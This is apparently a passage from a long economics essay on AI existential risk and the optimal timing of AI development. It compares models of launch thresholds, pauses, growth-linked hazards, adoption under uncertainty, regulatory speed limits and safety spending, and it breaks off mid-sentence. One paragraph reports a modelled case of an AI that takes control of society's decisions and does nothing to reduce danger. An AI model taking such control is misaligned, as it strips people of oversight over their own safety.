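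Slower progress makes the disagreement matter much more. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut AI risk by about 1 percent. It finds that delay lowers total risk if the only other dangers are natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics. If the 1 percent is a proportional cut, Binder's formula gives the same result. With Ord's figures for these dangers, the launch threshold is about 0.3 percent. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent, the threshold rises to 9 percent, and someone who puts the launch risk at 5 percent should not wait at all. Most of the difference comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, which are very hard to estimate.

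Binder keeps the background hazard constant in these calculations. Bostrom expects it to rise as other powerful technologies appear, which would shorten the wait.

A government may also care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thinks nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of destroying it each year, it should launch AI at any extinction risk below 8.7 percent, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk falls to 0.9 percent. Binder warns that sharing safety techniques could therefore backfire. Suppose a new technique cuts the launch risk from 12 to 6 percent. The government would have waited at 12 percent, but it launches at 6 percent and exposes everyone to that risk of extinction.

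### Pauses that also delay growth

Binder's planner cares only about survival. Houlden adds pauses to Jones's first model, in which the planner also values income and discounts the future. The economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI and 30 percent with it, but AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year it runs. A pause reduces the yearly risk that AI will carry once it is running, but delays the faster growth.

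Houlden first considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The effect on total discounted welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent, depending on the curvature of utility, the discount rate and the size of the reduction in risk.

The planner can also choose the length of the pause. If the risk falls by about 10 percent a year and utility has little curvature, Houlden finds optimal pauses of 5 years and, at a lower discount rate, 13 years. These reduce the yearly risk to 0.6 and 0.27 percent respectively. The original table showed no worthwhile pause in several other cases, but Houlden reported in August 2025 that the code behind it contained an error. The code had compared only similar pause lengths, so it missed better ones further away. With the corrected code, some pause is optimal in cases where the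 table had shown none.

If γ = 2 and the risk falls at the same rate as before, the best pause is five or six years at a discount rate of 4 percent, 15 years at 2 percent and 24 years at 1 percent. Pausing raises welfare by only 1.2 percent at most, because the planner has little to gain from AI when γ = 2.

The discount rate matters in Binder's model too. Houlden notes that a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other causes affects a planner in the same way as a 1 percent discount rate. If Binder's planner discounted the future at 1 percent, the background hazard would in effect rise from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. The launch threshold would rise from 0.9 to 9.5 percent, and the wait from a starting risk of 50 percent would fall from 38 years to 16. The case for a delay of several decades therefore depends on giving people born later almost the same weight as people alive today.

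### A pause that becomes permanent

A long delay could also turn into lasting stagnation. In Binder's model, a permanent pause is as bad as a failed launch, because the background hazard eventually kills everyone.

How much this matters depends on the starting risk. If a launch today carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, waiting 16 years would raise humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 95 to 97.5 percent, but a 2.6 percent chance that the pause becomes permanent would cancel the gain. If the starting risk is 50 percent, the pause is worthwhile unless the chance of permanence exceeds 48 percent. For people now alive, that threshold was 24 percent.

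The chance that a pause becomes permanent probably also grows with its length, since a ban that lasts for decades creates laws and agencies that outlive the people who set it up. If that chance were 1 percent in each year of waiting, it would have the same effect as a 1 percent discount rate and cut the 38-year wait to 16 years. I find this a stronger objection to a long delay than the welfare lost while waiting, because a permanent pause loses nearly all of a future that lasts a billion years, while a delay of a few decades loses a negligible part of it.

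### Doubts about a long and good future

The future may not be that long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who believe existential risk is high should put a lower value on reducing it. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper reports Thorstad's finding that the case for reducing the risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

Suppose every century carries the same extinction risk, r, and produces welfare w. The future is then worth about w/r, so removing this century's risk entirely is worth r · w/r = w, or one century of welfare, however large r is. At Ord's total risk of 1 in 6 per century, including AI, humanity can expect to last about 600 years. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of six years rather than 10 million.

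Defenders of *Astronomical Waste* can reply that the risk will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. Binder builds this in by assuming that aligned AI ends all other dangers. Thorstad's argument lowers the stakes of the whole decision, but weakening Binder's assumption doesn't make an early launch more attractive, because a launch that does less to protect humanity justifies less risk. If aligned AI removed only half of the background hazard, and the planner wanted humanity to last as long as possible, the launch threshold would fall by half. The wait from a starting risk of 50 percent would then rise from 38 to 44 years.

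A different objection concerns who lives in the future. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* says the usual argument treats the earlier deaths and avoidable suffering of people now alive as negligible compared with the loss of all future generations of humans. But a utilitarian counts welfare regardless of who experiences it, so if AIs replaced humanity and had good lives, the loss would be smaller than the argument assumes.

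Under Binder's formula, if a future run by misaligned AIs were half as valuable as a human one, the launch threshold would double to 1.9 percent, and a planner facing a starting risk of 50 percent would wait 31 years. If the AI-run future were 90 percent as valuable, the same planner would wait 16 years. The objection removes the case for waiting only if the planner is nearly indifferent between the two futures.

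Binder leaves out outcomes worse than extinction, such as lasting and widespread suffering. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the threshold would fall to about 0.5 percent and the wait would grow to 44 years. But if the future would probably be bad even after a successful launch, a planner who wants the greatest total welfare would have no reason to delay a launch to protect it.

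### Extinction and separate deaths

Much of the disagreement between these models and Jones's comes down to whether extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Jones treats the two as equally bad.

The two come out equal in Jones's second model, even though its planner counts people born later, because births are proportional to population. If a tenth of the population dies, every later generation is a tenth smaller. Real populations, by contrast, can recover from disasters short of extinction.

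Whether humanity can recover from a catastrophe greatly affects how bad it is. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live and humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years, as it would if the background risk of extinction were 0.1 percent a year. If a tenth of the population died and later generations were as large as they would have been anyway, the loss would equal about four years of the world's welfare. A 10 percent chance of extinction means the same expected number of deaths, but the expected loss is a tenth of 1,000 years, or 100 years. The extinction risk is therefore 25 times as bad, and the ratio grows with the length of the future.

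A planner who doesn't look so far ahead can also count a risk of extinction as worse than the same expected number of deaths, by giving less weight to each additional person. If welfare rose with the square root of population, the certain death of a tenth of humanity would lower it by about 5 percent, but a one-in-ten chance of extinction would lower expected welfare by 10 percent. The 8 percent cutoff that harsimony obtained from Jones's second model depends on a similar adjustment.

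A critic of Bostrom's 2026 paper used the asymmetry to challenge the 97 percent cutoff. The critic compared a launch that has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. The two are equally good in Bostrom's simplest model. The critic argued that most people would find the second launch horrifying, but that the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

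Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. He added that the second launch would leave some people dead and others with very long lives, which matters to anyone who cares about equality. These are reasons to judge the second launch more harshly than we would from the numbers alone. But they don't answer the point about future generations, because only the first launch could prevent those generations from existing.

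## The case that faster growth can lower total risk

In Binder's model, the danger from everything other than AI stays constant until someone launches AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let that danger rise or fall with technology as a whole. They object that models like Jones's treat a halt in progress as perfectly safe. In their model, the growth rate that gives humanity the best chance of surviving "may easily be high." Below that rate, faster growth involves no tradeoff because it makes people both richer and safer.

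### Standing still in a dangerous world

Suppose all the danger is state risk, so the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives a cumulative hazard, X, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is exp(−X). The same total can be added up by technology level instead of by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / speed] dA.

Moving twice as fast halves the time spent at each level, which halves the total risk from that level. If a level carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, staying for ten years adds 5 percentage points to X, and staying for five adds 2.5.

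Acceleration brings dangerous technologies sooner, so the yearly hazard may rise for a while. In this simple model, faster growth still doesn't make extinction more likely, because humanity has to pass through the same levels of technology anyway, but people living through the rise might conclude that it does. If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite and extinction is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out the odd consequence that people who care mostly about the near future have more reason to slow technology down than people who care about the distant future.

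A permanent halt freezes the hazard at its present level, so extinction is eventually certain, as in Binder's model. But it could take a long time. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century.

The objection to Jones changes his results only if AI reduces the background hazard, the risk of extinction from other dangers. A hazard that is the same with or without AI acts like a higher discount rate. The discount rate cancels out of his first model, so the planner still runs the AI for 40 years. But suppose that in his second model the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and a successful AI removes it. With γ = 2, growth of 10 percent and no health gains, the cutoff for acceptable AI risk then rises from 4.9 to 9.6 percent.

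### Why richer societies might choose safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. As in Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, the reason is that people buy more safety as they get richer. In the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, society can consume up to A but keeps only a fraction x, giving up the rest to make the world safer. The yearly hazard is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β,

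where δ̄ sets the overall scale and β is larger than α. Because α is positive, technology by itself makes the world more dangerous. Because β is larger, society can always reduce the hazard by holding consumption constant and devoting all the gains from new technology to safety.

A planner who maximizes discounted welfare spends nothing on safety while people are poor, so the hazard rises. As people get richer, the planner eventually gives up enough consumption for safety to make the hazard fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in pollution. Expecting faster growth later also makes the planner more careful now, because a catastrophe would destroy a better future.

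The hazard falls fast enough for indefinite survival only if γ is above 1. Utility then has a ceiling, and people close to it would rather have more safety than more consumption. With logarithmic utility, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the cumulative hazard is still infinite. The same curvature of utility that makes the planner in Jones's model wary of AI therefore gives civilization a chance of surviving indefinitely in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

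In an illustrative example of the model, γ is 1.5, technology grows 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 2 percent. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in roughly 25 years, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is 65 percent. A sudden leap that puts technology ten years ahead of schedule raises this chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

A permanent change in growth matters far more. Doubling the growth rate at least halves the cumulative hazard in this model, so growth of 4 percent would raise the survival chance to at least 81 percent, while growth of 1 percent would lower it to at most 42 percent. Growth that continues forever but keeps slowing may not be enough, because with the same parameters the growth rate after t years has to stay above 5/t, which is 5 percent after a century and 0.5 percent after a millennium.

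Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are not forecasts. Survival also requires giving up much of the growth in consumption. In the long run, technology grows by 2 percent a year but consumption by only 0.8 percent, because the rest goes toward safety.

### Danger from each new advance

Some dangers come from making an advance rather than from living with it. A virology experiment might release a pathogen, or a new AI might be uncontrollable as soon as it runs. To represent this transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the yearly hazard by speed^ζ. Dividing by speed gives a hazard per advance proportional to speed^(ζ−1).

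When ζ = 1, speed makes no difference to total risk. If humanity is going to carry out ten experiments and each has a 2 percent chance of ending the world, the total risk is 18 percent whether the experiments take five years or 20, because doing them sooner changes only when the danger occurs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner read Jones's models this way. Hurrying makes experiments more dangerous if ζ is above 1 and less dangerous if it is below 1.

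Stopping permanently after five of the ten experiments avoids the risk of the other five, but slowing down only postpones it.

Popular accounts of the argument tend to miss this distinction. In *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, James Pethokoukis reasons that if reaching safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger. Moving faster does reduce the danger that accumulates between steps, but it doesn't reduce the danger that comes from taking them.

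### The safest speed

When both kinds of risk are present, growing too slowly or too fast can be dangerous. The newest version, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), covers the case where the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning that doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly danger. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

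A small example shows why. Suppose humanity has to cross a dangerous stretch of technology that would take 50 years at today's speed, and is safe once it reaches the other side. Let m be the speed relative to today's, so the crossing takes 50/m years. The danger has three parts:

- a state risk of 0.2 percent a year;
- a risk from the advances themselves, which adds 10 percentage points to the cumulative hazard at any speed;
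- a risk from haste of 0.05 percent × m² a year.

Multiplying the yearly risks by the length of the crossing gives

X = 10%/m + 10% + 2.5% × m.

The first term, the state risk, shrinks as speed increases, while the last term, the risk from haste, grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at m = 2, where X is 20 percent and the catastrophe probability is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18 percent. The safest speed is neither zero nor infinite, because the state risk grows without limit as m approaches zero and the risk from haste dominates at very high speeds. Faster would always be safer if there were no risk from haste, and slower would always be safer if there were no state risk.

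More generally, the safest speed is

m* = [S / ((ζ − 1) · H)]^(1/ζ),

where S and H are the cumulative hazards from elapsed time and from haste at today's speed, and ζ is above 1. The fixed risk from the advances does not appear in the formula.

### The same probability with opposite advice

Swapping the two parts that depend on speed makes the state risk 0.05 percent a year and the risk from haste 0.2 percent × m². The total at today's speed stays the same, but the safest speed becomes half of today's instead of double.

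| Speed (today = 1) | Years to cross | Catastrophe probability, mostly from elapsed time | Catastrophe probability, mostly from haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 200 | 40% | 20% |
| ½ | 100 | 27% | 18% |
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 25 | 18% | 27% |
| 4 | 12.5 | 20% | 40% |

A p(doom) of 20 percent is consistent with either case. To choose a speed, a planner would also need to know how that probability would change if AI took twice as long to develop, and how much of the risk would remain regardless of speed.

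A much higher probability of catastrophe need not change the safest speed. If the fixed risk added 100 percentage points to the cumulative hazard instead of 10, the catastrophe probability at today's speed would be 68 percent in both cases, but the safest speed would still be double today's in one case and half of today's in the other. The larger fixed risk is a strong reason not to cross at all, if humanity has that option, but it isn't a reason to cross more slowly.

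### Is the AI transition unavoidable?

Whether humanity has that option matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a planner who ignores income must choose between a permanent halt, with a background hazard of b a year, and a single AI transition that ends all danger if it succeeds. At a discount rate of ρ, the halt is better if the transition risk exceeds b/(ρ + b). With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, that threshold is 9 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent, and 50 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. Only a planner who doesn't discount at all would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner judge policies by the chance of surviving forever, which is why they conclude that stagnation is fatal. Their standard gives the distant future much more weight than Jones's does.

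A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that speeding through the danger probably stops making sense if the peak risk is high enough, especially if the present risk is low. This is right if humanity could stay where it is, or if an acceleration carried it to the peak and then stalled there. But if the peak consists of state risk and humanity has to cross it, a higher peak makes it more important to get through quickly.

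Slowing AI also differs from slowing all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results concern speeding up all technologies together. They acknowledge that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. Similarly, a government could slow frontier AI while speeding up pandemic detection, although it would lose whatever faster AI progress would have contributed.

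The essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts that a technological standstill can be dangerous, but calls the choice a "risk-risk tradeoff" that leaves open whether to accelerate, favor protective technologies or stop. This fits the evidence better than Pethokoukis's conclusion that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all.

### How much does haste add to the danger?

Nobody has measured ζ for AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same split and assumes that the danger of an advance depends on its size and not on its speed, which corresponds to ζ = 1. The true value could be higher, because a company that releases models twice as often has half as long to test each one and may build the next model before anyone understands the last.

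The exact value of ζ can determine whether the advice is to speed up or slow down. In the table's right-hand case, ζ is 2, so doubling the speed quadruples the yearly danger from haste, and the safest speed is half of today's. If ζ were 1.1, doubling the speed would multiply that danger by 2.1, and the safest speed would be 2.3 times today's. People who agree on every risk at the present speed could therefore disagree about whether to speed up because they assume different values of ζ.

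A good policy response could make faster growth less dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once society is giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the parameters in their illustration. When several dangers arrive together, the planner takes more precautions, and each precaution protects against all of them.

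They warn that their formula exaggerates this effect. Some safety measures, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, protect against any number of experiments at once, but others, such as safety equipment, are needed in every laboratory. Testing AI models looks more like safety equipment, since each new model needs its own tests. The higher limit also doesn't apply until safety spending begins, which is still about 25 years away in their illustration. Until then, acceleration lowers transition risk only if ζ is below 1.

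### Does safety keep up?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth makes extinction certain. Safety measures improve over time regardless of technology, multiplying the hazard by 1/(1 + t)² at time t. Humanity might survive forever if technology advances with the square root of time, but extinction is certain if it advances in proportion to time or faster, because the hazard then does not fall fast enough.

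Bostrom's and Binder's timing models also assume that safety improves as time passes, which is why they can favor waiting. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, safety comes from technology and wealth, so slowing growth also delays safety. AI safety probably depends on both time and further technological progress, since researchers can learn some of what they need from existing AI systems, but perhaps not all of it.

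Even slow safety progress can justify some delay. In Binder's model, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk of 20 percent, a short delay improves humanity's chances if research reduces the launch risk by more than 0.4 percent of its current value each year. For a launch risk of 5 percent, the required rate is 1.9 percent, and for 50 percent it is only 0.1 percent. A high catastrophe probability is therefore a reason to go more slowly if safety improves with time.

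Thorstad doubts that wealth will bring safety. According to Harris, he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The newer model partly addresses this by making the hazard rise directly with technology, but it still assumes that β exceeds α, so that enough spending can always outweigh the added danger. If β does not exceed α, the hazard keeps rising at any growth rate unless people give up ever more of what they have.

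The argument's other weak point is its assumption that a wise planner sets policy. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Shulman argues that fear of being conquered can drive states to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but reply that policy would have to fail badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth.

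Present spending suggests that it might be. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They think this greatly understates the true effort because it leaves out regulation and work on smaller disasters that also helps prevent large ones. Even so, in their model, safety must take a growing share of what people could consume, and eventually most of it.

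AI could also take decisions about safety away from people. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that controls society's decisions and does nothing to reduce the danger. In that case, faster growth raises the extinction hazard, and greater wealth would not help because people who wanted more safety could no longer buy it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

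## The case for slow adoption while the danger is unknown

Most of the models so far give the planner a fixed probability of catastrophe. But nobody knows whether advanced AI is dangerous, and a planner who expects to find out has a reason to hold back until then. The strength of that reason depends on how society learns about the danger and whether it can undo a mistake.

### A disaster that may never come

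*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that any sector of the economy can adopt and that improves faster than the old one. The technology is dangerous with probability μ. If it is dangerous, a disaster eventually reveals its harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or aiding cyberattacks. Every sector using it then suffers yearly damages of one to five times its output. Sectors try to switch back to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being stuck with the new one.

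A dangerous technology has a yearly chance λ of causing the disaster, so each quiet year makes danger less likely. Starting from a prior of μ₀, the probability after t quiet years is

μ = μ₀ · exp(−λt) / [μ₀ · exp(−λt) + 1 − μ₀].

Acemoglu and Lensman set λ at 5 percent and the prior at 20 percent. The probability of danger then falls to 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3 percent after 43.

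The sectors with the least to lose should adopt first. Consider one whose damages would exactly cancel its output. If the new technology is R times as productive as the old one, switching gains R − 1 this year, measured in units of the old technology's output. But there is a chance μλη that disaster strikes this year and the sector cannot switch back. It would then lose everything the old technology would have produced from that point on, which is worth 1/(ρ − g₀) years of output, where ρ is the discount rate and g₀ is the old technology's growth rate. The sector should switch once

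R − 1 > μλη / (ρ − g₀).

In the paper's main example, the discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and η is 50 percent. The required lead in productivity is therefore 1.25 times μ. At a 20 percent probability of danger, the new technology must be 25 percent more productive, and at 5 percent it must be about 6 percent more productive.

More generally, a sector whose damages would be k times its output should switch when

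k < 1 + (ρ − g) · [(1 − 1/R)/(μλη) − 1/(R(ρ − g₀))],

where g is the new technology's growth rate. As μ falls and R rises, more sectors meet this condition. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and no disaster occurs, 3 percent of sectors should be using it after 20 years, 29 percent after 30 and 78 percent after 40. Adoption starts slowly because the early quiet years leave a lot of doubt.

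The table shows how the timing changes with the prior. In the last column, the new technology starts 10 percent more productive than the old one, while in the other two columns they start equally productive.

| Prior probability of danger | First sectors adopt | All sectors have adopted | First sectors adopt, with a 10% initial lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 years | 24 years | Immediately |
| 20% | 18 years | 43 years | 10 years |
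| 30% | 23 years | 51 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 32 years | 64 years | 25 years |

Some of the waiting in the middle columns has little to do with danger, because a technology that starts no better than the old one offers little at first. But even when the new technology starts 10 percent better, raising the prior from 5 to 30 percent delays adoption from immediately to 15 years later.

Irreversibility matters about as much as the prior. At a 20 percent prior, adoption should begin after 6 years and finish after 22 if only 10 percent of sectors would be stuck after a disaster. If 90 percent would be stuck, it should begin after 24 years and finish after 52. The planner in this model is risk neutral, so none of this caution comes from the curvature of utility that drives Jones's results.

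Waiting sacrifices little in the model partly because the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. If AI companies need revenue and experience with customers to improve their systems, slow adoption would also slow progress, and waiting would sacrifice more than these figures indicate.

### Why a better technology can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, whereas in Jones's models it is a reason to accept more risk. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6 percent, the first sectors should adopt it after 9 years instead of 18, because it overtakes the old technology sooner. After about 22 years, however, fewer sectors should be using the faster-growing technology than would be using the slower one. By year 40, the share is 30 percent for the faster technology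 and 78 percent for the slower one, and full adoption takes 59 years instead of 43.

Damages grow with the technology's power. At a 4 percent discount rate, permanent damages that grow by 2.6 percent a year have a present value equal to 71 years of damages at today's level. If they grow by 3.8 percent, the figure is 500 years. Delaying adoption by a year forgoes only that year's extra output, since a sector that waits can still adopt later. As the growth rate of damages approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

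The result holds only if damages exceed the technology's output. If they are smaller, faster growth justifies wider adoption. The extreme cases also depend on comparing growth and discount rates over an infinite future, so they are weak evidence about how to treat a technology whose growth might last a few decades.

### When learning requires use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not it uses the technology. They argue that people can recognize many potential misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the advice to adopt slowly can reverse if people learn about harms only by using AI.

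The model, which Gans (2024) sets out in an earlier manuscript of the same paper, has two periods. Suppose that both periods count equally, that using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit of 1 per period, and that a dangerous AI also does harm of 5. If μ is the probability that AI is dangerous, using it everywhere in the first period has an expected payoff of 1 − 5μ, which is positive if μ is below 20 percent.

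The planner might learn about the danger either by waiting or by using AI. In the first case, the planner knows by the second period whether AI is dangerous, regardless of how much the economy uses it. In the second, the chance of discovering a danger equals the share of the economy that uses AI. The table gives the best first step in each case.

| Source of learning | Can society stop using AI? | Prior 5% | Prior 15% | Prior 30% |
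|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Yes | Full use | Full use | Wait |
| Waiting | No | Full use | Wait | Wait |
| Use | Yes | Full use | Full use | Full use |
| Use | No | Full use | Use in 71% of the economy | Never use |

At a prior of 5 percent, the planner should use AI everywhere at once in all four cases. At 30 percent, if society can stop using AI, a planner who learns by waiting should hold off for one period, while a planner who learns by use should adopt it everywhere immediately. Full use has an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period, but a 70 percent chance of showing that AI is safe, which brings a benefit of 1 in the second. If AI proves dangerous, the planner stops. The total expected payoff is 0.2, compared with zero for never using AI.

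The advice reverses if evidence about the danger arrives with time alone. Otherwise, the planner learns nothing by delaying. How much the planner should use AI then depends on whether that use is reversible. If it is, using AI to learn whether it is dangerous is worthwhile at any prior probability of danger below one in three. If it is irreversible, full use is best only up to 11 percent, and above about 23 percent the planner should never start. Between those thresholds, partial use gives some chance of discovering the danger while keeping part of the economy out of its reach.

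Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. Economic Policy's summary of the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without releasing AI into real markets. Laboratory tests cannot show how millions of students or employers will change their behavior. They are more useful for harms that come directly from the system, such as helping someone design a pathogen.

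A middle course is to try AI on a limited scale first. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. If a trial in 1 percent of the economy revealed most of the harms, a planner could learn about them before wider adoption, and the best policy would move back towards delay. The two-period model rules this out by making the chance of discovering harms proportional to use.

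### Speed limits when companies know more than regulators

Companies may adopt AI faster than a planner would because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, the damages companies bear equal the square root of the damages to society, both measured as multiples of output. Companies then finish adopting after about 31 years, compared with 43 for the planner. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this if the regulator knew the damages in each one. A simpler policy that would also help is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the probability of danger has fallen far enough.

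Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know how a company learns or the company's exact goals. Their model allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time, including learning about side effects that appear only after years of wide use. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It cares more about the gains than society does, or less about the harms, and it cannot undo an advance once made.

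One proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The company can stay below the cap without penalty, and the regulator adjusts later caps as evidence arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, whatever the company learns privately, this policy leaves society at least as well off as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly, and that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee. The guarantee holds because a company this keen to advance will stop below the cap only if it has seen bad news or expects to learn something valuable by waiting. In either case society, which has more to lose, would want it to stop too. The drawback is that a company with private proof of safety must still obey the cap.

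If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy offering this guarantee that the regulator will never want to abandon. Suppose a different policy paid companies more as they approached the cap. Once a company was on its way, the regulator could do better by removing the reward, because it discourages the company from stopping when it receives bad news. Companies would anticipate the change and adjust in advance.

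The model can also include safety research that gradually makes a dangerous technology safe. Waiting then gives researchers time to fix problems as well as find them, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy.

The guarantee doesn't protect society from a wrong estimate of the danger. The regulator and the company start from the same prior, and the regulator uses it to set the caps. A regulator who initially puts the danger at 5 percent will generally set looser limits than one who puts it at 30 percent, and the theorem doesn't establish which estimate is right.

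### Planning for a prior that may be wrong

Economists have developed decision rules for planners who distrust their own probabilities. The most relevant recent paper, *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza 2025), cites disagreement about AI, including Jones's work on extinction, as motivation. It applies the rules to medical treatment, asset pricing and macroeconomics, but not to Jones's problem.

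The main result is still relevant to disputes about p(doom). A planner who wants to maximize total welfare but fears that everyone's beliefs are distorted will adopt one person's belief instead of averaging them. Averaging becomes possible only under restrictive conditions, such as people having different tastes and some of them sharing at least one belief. The planner selects the belief that gives the highest welfare under a cautious criterion, so the chosen estimate of the danger will not necessarily be high.

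An older and simpler rule judges each option by the worst probability that the planner considers plausible. Suppose the risk cutoff is 25 percent and two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 5 and 30 percent. A planner who averages the estimates gets 17.5 percent and adopts AI, while one who follows the worst-case rule uses 30 percent and refuses. The refusal depends entirely on treating the 30 percent estimate as plausible, so the dispute shifts from the probability itself to which experts to include.

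### Does extinction give any warning?

In all these learning models, bad news is useful because people survive to act on it. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their 20 percent prior by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser misuses. But the disaster in their model leaves a functioning economy in which people can switch back to the old technology, which would be impossible after extinction.

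In Jones's first model, the planner with logarithmic utility who was unsure whether the yearly hazard was 1 or 2 percent chose to run the AI for seven and a half years. Revising the estimate along the way wouldn't change that plan, because the planner would learn only that humanity had survived so far, which any plan for year seven already assumes. If a test could reveal the true hazard before the start, the planner would run the AI for 40 years if the hazard was 1 percent and never start it if it was 2 percent. The expected gain over leaving the AI off would then rise from 0.6 percent to 6 percent.

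Warnings can also change the decision about a one-time launch. In the earlier example, AI raises the utility of a year of life from 6 to 8, so the risk cutoff is 25 percent. Suppose also that the discount rate is 2 percent, and that a dangerous AI has a 50 percent chance of causing extinction at launch while a safe one has none. A 5 percent prior probability of danger then gives an overall extinction risk of 2.5 percent, and a 30 percent prior gives 15 percent. Both risks are below the cutoff, so a planner who expects no warning should launch immediately.

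Suppose researchers could eventually determine for certain whether the AI is dangerous. With a prior of 5 percent, the answer is worth waiting for only if it will arrive within 2.7 years. With a prior of 30 percent, it is worth waiting up to 28 years. A five-year research program would therefore justify delay with the 30 percent prior but not with the 5 percent prior. If the research could detect only half of dangerous systems, the longest worthwhile waits would fall to 1.4 years for the 5 percent prior and 16 years for the 30 percent prior.

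Useful warnings could come from weaker AI systems, failed safety tests or accidents that stop short of catastrophe, but they may not come. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught researchers a great deal. This is good evidence that use has been informative so far, but much weaker evidence about dangers that would appear only in more capable systems.

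The inference that quiet years are reassuring has the same problem. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that if a technology is dangerous, the danger is equally likely to come to light in any year. If AI cannot cause a catastrophe until it becomes more capable, 20 quiet years before that point would leave a 20 percent prior at 20 percent instead of lowering it to 8 percent. Waiting would then help only if researchers used the time to develop tests that could expose the danger before launch.

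## Spending on safety and monthly risk limits

Safety research takes money and computing power, so a planner can choose how much to spend on it as well as when to launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI's risks depend on the choices of the people who build it, so the chance of disaster is not fixed. Two models treat the risk as something people can change. In one, a planner pays to lower the probability of catastrophe. In the other, a regulator limits both the danger in each month and how far development may fall behind schedule.

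### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even with no weight on future generations. He draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to avoid a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

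In the model, AI is coming whatever anyone does, and people face a one-time extinction risk at the end of a period of about ten years. Each person has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. The extinction risk δ(x) falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy a remaining life worth V, which β discounts to the present. Each person maximizes

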